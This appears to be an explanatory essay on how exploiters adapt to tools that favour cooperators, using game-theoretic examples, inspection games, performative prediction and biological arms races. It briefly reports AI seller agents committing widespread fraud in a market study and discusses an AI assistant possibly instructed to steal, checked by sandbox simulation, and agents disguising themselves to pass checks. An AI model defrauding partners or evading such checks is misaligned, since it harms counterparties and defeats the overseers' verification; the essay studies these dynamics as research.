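# Counter-adaptation by exploiters and how long cooperators keep an advantage

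## Cooperators, exploiters and capabilities that favour one side

Many skills and tools make cooperation easier. Traders check each other's claims, states send inspectors to each other's weapons sites, and some birds recognise their own eggs and throw out a stranger's. Some of these capabilities help cooperators more than exploiters, at least while they are new. Exploiters then adapt, and the advantage may shrink, disappear or last. Researchers in evolutionary biology, game theory and computer security have long studied such contests. Whether the advantage lasts also matters in practice for Cooperative AI, the study of how people and AI systems can improve their joint welfare, because researchers there have to choose which capabilities to build.

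In a hypothetical online market, buyers pay before they see the goods. Most sellers ship what they described, but some ship junk. A firm then introduces a tool that lets traders verify each other's claims. A seller who says she has a thousand units in stock attaches a warehouse record, and the buyer's software checks it. For the first few months, honest sellers pass, cheats fail, and buyers who had stayed away come back. Then some cheats work out what the software checks. They rent real stock for the day of the check, or buy an old account with a clean history, and pass too. Honest traders go on paying for the checks, and buyers now trust a passed check more than they should.

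The case is invented, but AI agents already trade in experimental markets with a similar weakness. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes trade in credence goods, services such as repairs where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Over repeated rounds, the AI sellers got away with widespread fraud, apparently because the AI buyers looked mostly at the price. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), which covers the penalties a marketplace can set for dishonest agents, cites several earlier studies in which AI agents behaved worse once honesty no longer gave them the highest payoff.

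A *cooperator* is an agent that gives something up or takes a risk for mutual gain and does not take advantage of partners who do the same. An *exploiter*, which biologists often call a "cheat", takes the benefit of others' cooperation without returning it. Both terms describe behaviour regardless of motive, so a parasite can be an exploiter. A *cooperative capability* is a skill or tool that helps agents reach mutually beneficial outcomes, such as the verification tool. It has *asymmetric benefit* if it helps cooperators more than it helps exploiters. *Counter-adaptation* is a change in exploiters' behaviour or traits, such as renting stock for the day of the check, that reduces the capability's benefit to cooperators.

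### The basic games

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to exploit. Two traders meet once, and each either deals honestly or cheats. The table lists the row trader's payoff first.

| | Column trader cooperates | Column trader exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Row trader cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row trader exploits | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Exploiting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against an exploiter. It therefore earns more whatever the partner does, but two traders who both reason this way earn 1 each when they could have earned 3 each by both cooperating.

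A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual exploitation is the only one in the table, since a trader who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation doesn't qualify because a trader who switches to exploitation alone rises from 3 to 5.

In a *mixed equilibrium*, several behaviours coexist because each does equally well. Suppose a check costs a buyer 1, and a buyer who skips it and meets a cheat loses 5. Compared with dealing honestly, a seller gains 2 by cheating a buyer who doesn't check and loses 2 by cheating one who does. The equilibrium is reached when one seller in five cheats and half the buyers check. Buyers then lose 1 on average whether or not they check, and sellers earn the same on average whether or not they cheat. A fifth of sellers still cheat even though the check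 never makes a mistake, because buyers would stop paying for checks if cheats became any rarer.

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade it. Exploitation is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a lone cooperator among exploiters earns 0, while the exploiters earn 1 from each other. Cooperation is not stable because a lone exploiter among cooperators earns 5, while the cooperators earn 3 from each other.

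*Replicator dynamics* is a model in which behaviours with above-average payoffs become more common, either because successful individuals leave more offspring or because others copy them. With two behaviours, the share of cooperators, *x*, changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference between the cooperators' payoff and the exploiters'. In the table, the average payoff is 3*x* for cooperators and 1 + 4*x* for exploiters, so the cooperators' share falls from any starting mix. When cooperators make up 90 percent of the population, for example, their average payoff is 2.7 and the exploiters' is 4.6.

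### How asymmetric benefit became a criterion

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) groups cooperative capabilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It notes that much of what helps agents cooperate also helps them coerce, which it defines as getting something from another through threats or force. An agent that understands what its partner wants also has a good idea of where the partner is vulnerable. One that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. Learning to communicate with partners whose interests differ involves learning to send messages they will believe, which is a skill liars also need.

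This led them to ask whether anyone can identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful" for cooperation, as opposed to coercion. They meant cooperation that is Pareto-improving, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Asymmetric benefit is a criterion based on this question, but with exploiters in place of coercers. This change matters less than it might seem to, because although a cheat who slips past a check threatens nobody, Dafoe and colleagues give deception as an example of a coercive capability.

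Their candidates include trusted mediators, reputation systems, norms against lying and trusted hardware that can verify observations. They suggest that commitments binding several parties, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than one-sided commitments do. Skill at cheap talk may also favour cooperation, since listeners can ignore a channel that does not benefit them. They present all of these as possibilities to investigate. The tool in the imagined market is the same kind of tool as the verifying hardware.

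The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million philanthropic commitment and with Dafoe among its trustees, made the idea part of its funding policy. It supports research that advances cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones, and calls this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". It counts a capability as cooperative if it raises social welfare "in a wide range of environments".

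*Dual-use* began as a Cold War export-control term for things with both civilian and military uses, and now covers any technology with both benign and harmful uses. *Back-fire Risks*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, applies the term to several capabilities central to cooperative AI. Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and feel, makes an agent a better partner and also a better manipulator. The ability to make commitments can support both agreements and extortion. Social norms cannot function without sanctioning, or strategic punishment, though it may seem undesirable in an AI system. The unit extends the label to essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others.

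If nearly everything useful for cooperation is dual-use, funders cannot decide what to support from that label alone. A capability is dual-use if someone can do harm with it, whichever side gains more. Sanctioning, for example, could be dual-use and still heavily favour cooperators in a market where most of the punishment falls on cheats. Funders therefore need some way to measure how much a capability helps cooperators and how much it helps exploiters.

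Researchers have begun to measure capabilities that favour cooperators. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) adapts the negotiation board game Diplomacy into a benchmark for language models. One of its design criteria is that playing well should depend more on capabilities that promote cooperation among all players than on other capabilities. In standard Diplomacy only one player can win, so a good player will probably spend much of their effort deceiving and undermining the others.

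The Cooperative AI Foundation has since invited theoretical and empirical studies of how far the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible. The call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, was a high priority in the foundation's 2025 grant round. Applicants may study whether a given capability helps or harms cooperation overall, or only in particular settings. The foundation also awarded a 2025–2026 grant to Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop ways to measure AI systems' coercive capabilities, some of which are also essential for cooperation.

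Funders are supporting tools like those the imagined traders used. In 2026 the foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA in a $10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety, whose aims include infrastructure for trustworthy interaction between agents. One of the papers behind the funding call proposes a way for agents to make contracts securely without intermediaries.

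### A test that exploiters can overturn

A capability can pass the test of asymmetric benefit at first and fail it once exploiters have responded. The trading example shows that a small response may be enough. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, but every cooperator pays 0.2 to check each partner and refuses to deal with anyone who fails. A refused deal leaves both sides with 1. As long as exploiters always fail the check, they earn 1 whomever they meet, while cooperators earn 0.8 + 2*x*. Cooperators spread once they make up more than a tenth of the market, and eventually earn 2.8 each.

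If exploiters learn to pass a fraction *q* of the checks, a lone exploiter among cooperators earns 1 + 4*q*, which exceeds the cooperators' 2.8 once *q* is above 0.45. Exploiters then out-earn cooperators at every mix of the two, and the market returns to the general cheating that existed before the tool, even though the check may still catch more than half of the exploiters it meets. The example also overstates the tool's benefit, because it leaves out traders who cooperate without checking. They would save the fee while exploiters were rare, multiply and displace checkers, and give exploiters easy targets.

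Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin came close to raising this point in a seminar for the foundation in March 2022. In the abstract of *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, they argue for skills that "robustly" improve social welfare over skills that are dangerously dual-use, and they present early work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence. The abstract doesn't mention exploiters who adapt, though "robustly" could be stretched to cover them. *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*, a forum post by a member of the foundation's staff, defines cooperative intelligence as an ability that holds up in a wide range of environments "and with a wide range of other agents". Those agents presumably include exploiters who have learned to beat the capability. But such exploiters do not exist when the capability is new, so whoever runs the test has to build them or guess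 what they will do.

The foundation's more recent list, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* by Cecilia Tilli, has the same difficulty. Tilli proposes studying separate properties of agents, including skill at assessing who is trustworthy and "exploitability", or how easily others can take advantage of an agent. She doesn't claim that any property is desirable in itself, since that depends on the agent's other properties and on where people deploy it. She also warns that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another. Both of these properties depend on the opponents an agent faces, so a high score for spotting today's cheats is weak evidence that the agent will spot cheats who have studied it.

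Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to adapt to one another routinely, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists selection pressures among its seven risk factors. Its recommendations include evaluating the cooperative capabilities of models and running open-ended simulations to see how populations of agents change. Combining the two would give roughly the test needed for asymmetric benefit, in which researchers measure what a capability does for each side, let the population adapt, and measure again.

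Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) seem to come closest to stating this problem in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that deploying a capable system changes the world it was built for, since people alter their habits, institutions rewrite their rules and other AI systems retrain. A benchmark, by contrast, "is not an adaptive counterparty", they point out. In their opening scenario, AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings and restaurants respond by overbooking. Restaurants that are officially full end the evening with empty tables, although every system has done its own task flawlessly. They call this pattern self-undermining because the harder a system exploits regularities in past data, the faster others adapt and make those regularities obsolete.

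They define a gap between a system's performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded. Measuring asymmetric benefit requires two such comparisons, one for cooperators and one for exploiters. A capability could lose much of its value for everyone and still favour cooperators, or keep most of its value while the gains shift to exploiters.

Adaptation does not always work against the defender. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) first models cyber attackers who choose their best response to a bank's defences but never become more capable. It then replaces this "snapshot" with a race in which both sides keep improving. In the race, the advantage of structural measures grows with the attacker's rate of improvement.

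## The advantage at first deployment and the advantage after adaptation

Three measures describe what a capability does for cooperators: one before exploiters adapt, one after, and one over the whole period.

*V*₁(*e*) is the cooperators' average payoff when they have the capability and exploiters behave in way *e*, and *V*₀(*e*) is their average payoff without it when exploiters behave the same way. The *first-deployment advantage* is the gain from the capability while exploiters still behave as they did before it arrived. If *e*₀ is that earlier behaviour, the advantage is *F* = *V*₁(*e*₀) − *V*₀(*e*₀).

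The *long-run advantage* compares two equilibria. If exploiters end up behaving in way *a* with the capability and in way *b* without it, *L* = *V*₁(*a*) − *V*₀(*b*). The baseline is the equilibrium without the capability because exploitation may have been spreading anyway. If it was, measuring from the starting point would attribute to the capability a decline it didn't cause.

The *discounted sum*, *S*, adds up the cooperators' gains over all periods, giving later gains less weight. If *G*ₜ is the gain in period *t*, then *S* = *G*₀ + *δG*₁ + *δ*²*G*₂ + …, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Unlike *F* and *L*, *S* depends on how fast exploiters learn. It is a separate question which of these measures should decide whether a capability is worth building.

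### A worked example

Suppose a cooperator meets a partner who is either honest or an exploiter. The cooperator can deal without checking, refuse to deal, or check the partner, which lowers its payoff by 0.5, and deal only if the partner passes. Honest partners cooperate too, but "cooperator" here means only the agent who decides whether to check. The table gives the payoffs for a check that is always right, with the cooperator's payoff first.

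| | Partner is honest | Partner exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Deal without checking | 4, 4 | −2, 6 |
| Refuse | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Check first | 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 1 |

If half of partners exploit, a deal without checking is worth 1 on average, the same as refusing. Checking is worth 2, the average of 3.5 and 0.5, so the advantage at first deployment is 1.

Without the tool, cooperators cannot get a payoff above 1 in the long run. Whenever they deal without checking their partners, a partner gets 6 by exploiting them and 4 by being honest, so partners turn to exploitation until cooperators refuse to deal. With the tool, cooperators' long-run payoff depends on whether exploiters can disguise themselves.

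Suppose they can't. A check that catches an exploiter gives the cooperator 1 instead of −2, a saving of 3. If a share *x* of partners exploit and the check catches a fraction *d* of them, checking saves 3*dx* on average. Cooperators are indifferent between checking and not checking when this equals the fee of 0.5, which gives *x* = 1/(6*d*). With a perfect check, the share is 1/6 and cooperators earn 3. The long-run advantage is 2, double the advantage at first deployment, because the risk of being checked leads many partners to deal honestly. A trial that holds exploiters' behaviour fixed will miss this deterrent effect.

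Now suppose exploiters can give up 0.5 of their payoff for a disguise that halves their chance of being detected. In the equilibrium without disguises, 40 percent of cooperators check, which keeps an exploiter's average payoff at 4, the same as an honest partner's. An exploiter who adopts the disguise then earns 4.5, so the disguise spreads. The market reaches a new equilibrium when a third of partners exploit and 60 percent of cooperators check, and cooperators then earn 2.

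If the disguise cuts detection to 20 percent, an exploiter earns at least 4.5 after paying for it, even when every cooperator checks. Exploiting is then always profitable, so cooperators end up refusing every deal and gain nothing from the tool.

| | No disguise | Disguise halves detection | Disguise cuts detection to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run exploiting share | 1/6 | 1/3 | So high that cooperators refuse |
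| Cooperators who check | 40% | 60% | None |
| Cooperators' long-run payoff | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| First-deployment advantage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run advantage | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, ten-month delay | 13.5 | 10 | 6.5 |

The first-deployment advantage is the same in every column, so it can't be used to predict the long-run outcome. As long as cooperators are willing to deal, their long-run payoff is 4 − 1/*d*, where *d* is the detection rate. This payoff falls to 1, the value of refusing, when detection drops to a third. A check that still catches three exploiters in ten therefore gives cooperators no long-run benefit over refusing.

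The discounted sums assume that exploiters take ten months to respond, that the market then jumps to its new equilibrium, and that each month counts 90 percent as much as the one before. If exploiters needed only one month, the sums would be 19, 10 and 1. Fast adaptation helps cooperators when exploiters respond by becoming honest, but hurts them when exploiters respond with an effective disguise.

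The jump also makes the tool look better than it is, because cooperators may not notice that it has stopped working. When half of partners exploit and detection has fallen to 20 percent, a cooperator who still relies on the check earns 0.8, less than by refusing. If exploiters grow to 80 percent of partners and cooperators still rely on the check, the payoff falls to about −0.8. If cooperators take long enough to notice, the discounted sum could be negative even though the first-deployment advantage is 1 and the long-run advantage is zero.

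### Why exploiters persist

As in the earlier market where a fifth of sellers cheated, exploiters persist even when checks are perfectly accurate, because checking stops being worthwhile when exploiters are rare. Birds that rarely meet brood parasites may likewise benefit from relaxing burdensome defences.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, study the same structure in law enforcement. Citizens choose whether to commit a crime, and inspectors choose whether to inspect at a cost *k*, receiving a reward *r* for each criminal they catch. The equilibrium crime rate is *k*/*r*. In the trading example, the cost is 0.5 and the reward is 3*d*, so the equilibrium rate is again 1/(6*d*).

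The criminals' own gains and penalties don't appear in this formula, a result known as the paradox of the inspection game. Suppose the market fined exploiters, so that each one caught by a check lost 4 instead of earning 1. Only 20 percent of cooperators would then need to check to hold exploitation steady, but a sixth of partners would still exploit, and cooperators would still earn 3.

Cheaper checks reduce exploitation. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a case in which Alice must decide whether to entrust $100,000 to an AI assistant whose maker, Bobble, may have told it to steal the money. An honest assistant would earn each of them $25,000. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer run the assistant in a sandbox and learn what it will do. In the equilibrium where they do business, Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time, and Alice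 runs the simulation five times in six and otherwise trusts the assistant without checking.

If the simulation became somewhat cheaper, Bobble would cheat less and Alice would simulate just as often. Alice has to simulate often enough to keep Bobble indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and the fee doesn't change that rate because Bobble doesn't pay it. In the trading example, halving the fee would halve the exploiting share to 1/12, while 40 percent of cooperators would still check.

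Alice's game still has a second equilibrium, in which Bobble cheats so often that Alice walks away without checking. The trading example has one too. If nine in ten partners were exploiting when the perfect check became available, a cooperator would earn 0.8 by using it and 1 by refusing, so nobody would use it. The long-run advantage of 2 therefore depends on the check becoming available while enough partners are still honest.

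### Circling the equilibrium

Calculating an equilibrium doesn't show that a population will reach it. Under replicator dynamics, the trading market never settles. Let *x* be the share of partners who exploit and *y* the share of cooperators who check. With a perfect check and no disguise, and with both sides adapting at the same speed, the shares change at these rates:

- Exploiting changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 5*y*), so it spreads when fewer than 40 percent of cooperators check.
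- Checking changes at the rate *y*(1 − *y*)(3*x* − 0.5), so it spreads when more than a sixth of partners exploit.

Suppose half of partners exploit and 40 percent of cooperators check. Checking spreads, and exploitation starts to fall. Checking peaks at about 66 percent of cooperators, when exploiters are down to a sixth of partners. That is enough checking to keep exploitation falling, and exploiters reach a low of just under 2 percent. Checking keeps declining to about 17 percent, and by then exploiters are recovering. The market eventually returns to its starting point and repeats the cycle.

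Ishikawa and Fontanari prove that such a system follows closed loops around the equilibrium. Each population responds to the current state of the other, so it always overshoots. They also show that the average crime rate over a full loop equals the equilibrium rate. In the trading market, a cooperator who always checks and one who never checks both average 3 over the cycle. So the long-run advantage is a fair description of the average, even though the market keeps cycling. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) includes a similar proof for a game whose replicator dynamics are chaotic.

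A single measurement could still be badly misleading. An evaluator who took it when exploiters were at 2 percent might conclude that the tool had almost eliminated them, or that nobody needed it any more.

In small populations, the cycle can also end. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied peers with higher payoffs, with 100,000 runs for each setting. Chance eventually eliminated one of the two behaviours in each group. Crime usually died out when penalties were very heavy and, surprisingly, also when they were barely larger than the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over when penalties were between these extremes.

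When inspectors were extremely scarce, the outcome depended on the initial crime rate. If crime began below *k*/*r*, inspection tended to die out first, and criminals then took over. If it began above that level, every inspector ended up inspecting and crime disappeared. In the first case vigilance failed because exploiters were rare, but this result depends on the assumption that a behaviour can never return once nobody practises it. Real buyers who had stopped checking would presumably start again after enough thefts.

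### Absolute and relative gains

The measures so far cover only the cooperators' *absolute gain*, the change in their own payoff. Their *relative gain* is that change minus the change in exploiters' payoffs. Asymmetric benefit refers to relative gain, which can have the opposite sign from absolute gain, as in the trading example.

Before the tool arrives, cooperators refuse to deal and everyone earns 1. At first deployment, cooperators gain 1 and exploiters gain nothing, because every exploiter fails the check. In the long run with no disguise, cooperators gain 2. The remaining exploiters gain 3, because partners who exploit and partners who don't must both earn 4 to coexist in equilibrium. With a perfect check, cooperators therefore gain more than exploiters at first, but after adaptation each remaining exploiter gains more than each cooperator.

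Cooperators are much better off than they were, and exploiters have fallen from half of partners to a sixth, so it would be odd to call this tool a failure. The per-head comparison of payoffs leaves out the fall in exploiters' numbers. It also makes the tool look as if it helped exploiters, when the tool mostly reopened a market in which some people still cheat. An evaluation should therefore report the exploiting share alongside both sides' payoffs. Relative payoffs still matter for predicting change, because under replicator dynamics they determine which behaviour spreads.

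Alice's game has the same pattern. Compared with walking away, she gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation also improves the outcome for both sides in a broad class of trust games. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it helps only the player who simulates. In some games it leaves both worse off, for example when the simulated player will cooperate only if they can keep some information private. The long-run advantage can therefore be negative, though not in the trading example, because cooperators there can always refuse.

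Dafoe and colleagues rely on absolute gains when they suggest that large and widely shared increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare. They hope that any accompanying gains in coercive skill will largely cancel out, while the cooperative gains add up. In the trading market, disguises and better checks would offset each other while honest deals continued. The case with 20 percent detection shows that exploiters' gains need not cancel out in this way.

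### Partners who randomise

Exploiters can sometimes make a check worthless without making its result wrong. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) return to the trust game with a partner, Bob, who sends a robot to act for him. Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate, but she can't predict what it will actually do. Alice and Bob would each earn $20,000 if the robot cooperated, but Alice would lose $100,000 if it stole from her.

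A robot that always cooperates would pass Alice's inspection, but so would one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and it would earn Bob more. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83 percent, where trusting the robot is barely worthwhile for Alice. Having already paid for the inspection, she would still deal, but her profit wouldn't cover the fee. She expects this, so she doesn't inspect. Even though the inspection is perfectly accurate, the only equilibrium is the same as without it, and she refuses to deal.

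The check regains its value if Alice can trust Bob partially, for instance through a safer but less profitable arrangement. If Bob cooperated less than about 88 percent of the time, she would switch to partial trust, which gives him a lower payoff, so he has a reason to stay above that rate. In this case, whether the capability stays useful after exploiters adapt depends on what else cooperators can do with the information.

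### Optimisation that undermines itself

Trivedi and colleagues state the problem more generally in an appendix to their paper on solipsistic superintelligence. An agent follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions in each situation. Standard models assume that the agent's choice of policy doesn't affect how the world responds to each action or which outcomes it rewards. A problem has *endogenous non-stationarity* if deploying the policy changes either of these because other people or systems adapt to it. Seasonal changes in demand don't count, since they would have happened anyway.

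Trivedi and colleagues calculate the train-test-deploy gap by subtracting deployed performance from historical performance. In the trading example, the historical figure is 2 and the later figures are 3, 2 and 1, so the gap is −1 without a disguise, 0 when a disguise halves detection, and 1 when it cuts detection to 20 percent. If the market was already in equilibrium before the tool arrived, the gap equals the first-deployment advantage minus the long-run advantage. Trivedi and colleagues focus on cases where adaptation makes things worse, but under their definition the gap can also be negative, if exploiters respond by becoming honest.

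Optimisation is *self-undermining* if changes that raise performance on historical data lower it after others respond. Suppose a developer can build a broad check that catches 90 percent of today's exploiters, or a narrow one that catches all of them by looking for a single mark. Exploiters can adopt a disguise that lowers their payoff by 0.5 and cuts detection to 50 percent for the broad check and 20 percent for the narrow one. In a trial where half of partners exploit, cooperators earn 2 with the narrow check and 1.85 with the broad one. After exploiters adapt, cooperators earn 1 with the narrow check and 2 with the broad one, so a developer who optimised the trial score would choose the check that does worse after adaptation.

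Trivedi and colleagues also give sufficient conditions for this to happen:

- Other agents choose their best response to the policy.
- Those responses change smoothly as the policy changes.
- Improvements on historical data would also help in deployment if nobody adapted.
- The adaptations harm the agent that deployed the policy.

An improvement's effect in deployment is then the sum of a positive direct effect and a negative effect through other agents' responses. If those responses are strong enough, the net effect is negative.

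The argument is sound, but its conditions already contain much of the conclusion. One condition is that adaptation is harmful, which leaves only the question of whether it is strong enough, so the argument can't show how often real capabilities undermine themselves. That condition fails in the trading market when there is no disguise, because partners who turn honest are good for cooperators. The smoothness condition may also fail, because exploiters either buy a disguise or don't, and their behaviour can therefore change abruptly.

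A group of adapting agents may also have several equilibria, some much worse than others. Trivedi and colleagues define *equilibrium selection risk* as the welfare lost when deployment moves a group from one equilibrium to a worse one, and suggest that the timing and scale of deployment may determine which equilibrium the group reaches. They add that a group can take an extremely long time to reach the equilibrium identified in theory as most robust. For some kinds of adaptation, the time grows exponentially with the number of agents. An advantage that takes several lifetimes to appear would add almost nothing to a discounted sum of payoffs.

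### Predictions that change what they predict

The appendix builds on earlier work in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to forecast. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People also change how they appear to the model, as when loan applicants adjust their finances to improve their credit scores.

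Perdomo and colleagues define a model's *performative risk* as its average error on the data that people generate in response to that model, whereas ordinary machine learning minimizes average error on a fixed set of data. They also define the error of one model on data generated in response to another. Testing a new check on exploiters who are still adapted to the old one measures this second kind of error, which corresponds to first deployment. Performative risk corresponds to the long run, once exploiters have adapted to the new check.

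The usual remedy for changing behaviour is to retrain the model on fresh data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to changes in the model. The condition is *ε* < *γ*/*β*, where *ε* is that sensitivity, *γ* is how sharply the error function curves and *β* is how fast its slope can change. If the condition isn't met, retraining can go on forever without converging. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least a half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1.

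They tested this in a credit-scoring simulation based on 18,357 real records. Simulated applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to alter, but failed to settle when they were easy to alter. This is only partly evidence about real borrowers, since the researchers chose the rule by which applicants responded. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that when several predictors compete to forecast the same outcome, they can produce chaos if they update too aggressively.

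When retraining does settle, it reaches a *performatively stable* model, meaning that no other model has lower error on the data this one provokes. A different model might provoke different behaviour and predict it better. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from the best one, and they develop methods that directly minimise performative risk, a model's error on the data it provokes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they induce even when its performative risk is as high as possible. A developer who keeps updating a check until exploiters stop changing may therefore end up with a poor check.

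Trivedi and colleagues extend this framework to decisions made over time and to several agents with their own goals. The original version also assumes that deploying the same model produces the same response no matter when it is deployed. This assumption suits applicants who have a fixed set of tricks, but not exploiters who keep inventing new disguises, because the same check may then face a different response each year.

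## Red Queen dynamics and the ways an arms race can end

Cooperators' long-run advantage assumes an equilibrium that may never be reached if exploiters keep inventing new disguises. Biologists have studied such open-ended contests for decades, mostly between predators and prey or between parasites and hosts. A predator or parasite, like a cheat in a market, takes a benefit from its victim and returns nothing, although these species aren't cooperating with each other.

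### Constant extinction and the Red Queen

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a "law of extinction" based on patterns in the fossil record. According to a blog overview, *Red Queen hypothesis* (2020), he found that the probability of extinction within a family of organisms stayed constant across geological time. A lineage that had lasted fifty million years was about as likely to die out in the next million as one that had just appeared. This was puzzling because natural selection should make surviving lineages better suited to their surroundings over time, and so less likely to die out.

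Van Valen explained the constant extinction rate by arguing that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also evolving. When a plant evolves a stronger poison, the insects that eat it do worse until they evolve resistance, and then the plant does worse. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Nobody has found a direct test of the idea at the scale of whole lineages, and random disasters that strike old and young lineages alike would also produce a constant extinction rate.

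The term "Red Queen" was first used for extinction but is now used for adaptation. *Evolutionary Conflict* (Queller and Strassmann, 2018) defines Red Queen evolution as faster adaptation in at least one party because of conflict with others, usually with the implication of "little net improvement".

Both sides in an arms race can change a great deal even when neither gains on the other. Suppose prey escape half of all attacks, both species then evolve to run twice as fast, and prey still escape half. Both must now grow and maintain more muscle, and a prey animal that ran at the old speed would face faster predators. Queller and Strassmann point out that cheetahs are far faster, and mollusc shells far thicker, than they would need to be without enemies.

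A constant escape rate also does not show the long-run advantage of running faster, because that advantage depends on how fast the predators would have become if the prey had not sped up. If the predators would have become faster anyway, the advantage is large, because far fewer prey would escape without the extra speed. If the predators became faster only because the prey did, the advantage is negative, because the extra speed burdens the prey without helping them escape more often than before.

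Even the side that wins a conflict spends resources on it. Queller and Strassmann compare this with theft, whose cost to society includes locks, alarms, police and prisons as well as the stolen goods.

### What puts one side ahead

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, asked what decides the outcome of an arms race. They described an arms race as a repeating process in which an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation that changes the selection on the first. For example, thick shells favour crabs with strong claws, which in turn favour still thicker shells. They classified arms races by whether the two sides belong to the same species and whether they have opposing tasks or compete at the same task.

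| | Different species | Same species |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing tasks (asymmetric) | Brood parasites and their hosts | Queen and worker ants in conflict over investment in offspring |
| Same task (symmetric) | Competing species, which tend to diverge instead | Rival males |

The arms race between cooperators and exploiters is asymmetric because the two sides have opposing tasks. In a market, it also takes place within one population, because a trader can switch between cooperating and exploiting.

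Dawkins and Krebs's best-known proposal is the *life-dinner principle*. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one misses a meal. Foxes that fail often enough will starve, but they may reproduce first. Selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits than on foxes, and the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other.

For parasites, the same reasoning favours the exploiter. According to Frozen Evolution's *Application of the "life-dinner" principle*, a parasite that loses to its host's defences generally dies, whereas a host that loses usually suffers only reduced fitness. Exploiters that live entirely off cooperators might adapt faster for the same reason.

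Dawkins also proposed the *rare-enemy effect*. A defence burdens every animal that has it but helps only those that meet the enemy, so a common species may evolve little defence against a rare attacker. Buyers who stop paying for checks when cheats become scarce do so for the same reason.

The two ideas can lead to opposite predictions, and *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) works out which prevails. In its first model, prey die from predation or other causes, and predators die from failed hunting or other causes. The strength of selection on each species is the proportional gain in lifespan from a slight improvement in the outcome of attacks.

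Their formulas simplify to *k*/*p* for the strength of selection on prey and *h*/*p* for the strength of selection on predators, where *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds, *k* is the share of prey deaths due to the predator, and *h* is the share of predator deaths due to failed hunting. So prey are under stronger selection only if *k* is larger than *h*.

If predators cause 10 percent of prey deaths and failed hunting causes half of predator deaths, selection is five times stronger on the predators, even though in each chase the prey risks its life and the predator risks only a meal. Prey usually outnumber their predators, so each prey animal faces few attacks and *k* tends to be small. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds when all else is equal, but other differences between the species easily override it.

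If the rule also applies to markets, it favours professional cheats. Their whole income depends on getting past the checks, while an honest trader who seldom meets a cheat loses little by adapting slowly.

In a second model, McLean and colleagues let running speed evolve in both species. Either species could end up ahead, and the one with shorter generations didn't always do so, though it might be expected to evolve faster. Predators sometimes became so efficient that every attack succeeded, but often the success rate settled at a stable intermediate value.

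### Extinction, escape and cycles

Dawkins and Krebs describe four ways an arms race can turn out. One side may drive the other to extinction. One side may reach its optimum and so prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may reach a local optimum, where a small change by either would leave it worse off. Or the race may have no stable end and continue in cycles.

The birds of Guam are a documented case of extinction, although there was hardly an arms race. They had evolved without predators and lost defences that were presumably a burden to maintain. Queller and Strassmann recount that the brown tree snake wiped them out after people introduced it. A defence may seem useless while the enemy is absent, but a population that has lost it may not have time to evolve it again when the enemy arrives.

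Newts and garter snakes in western North America come close to the case where one side reaches its optimum at the other's expense. The newts' skin contains tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops nerve and muscle signals by blocking pores in the cells called sodium channels. Some newts carry 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Some garter snakes have altered sodium channels and can swallow a whole newt without lasting harm, but this resistance makes them move more slowly.

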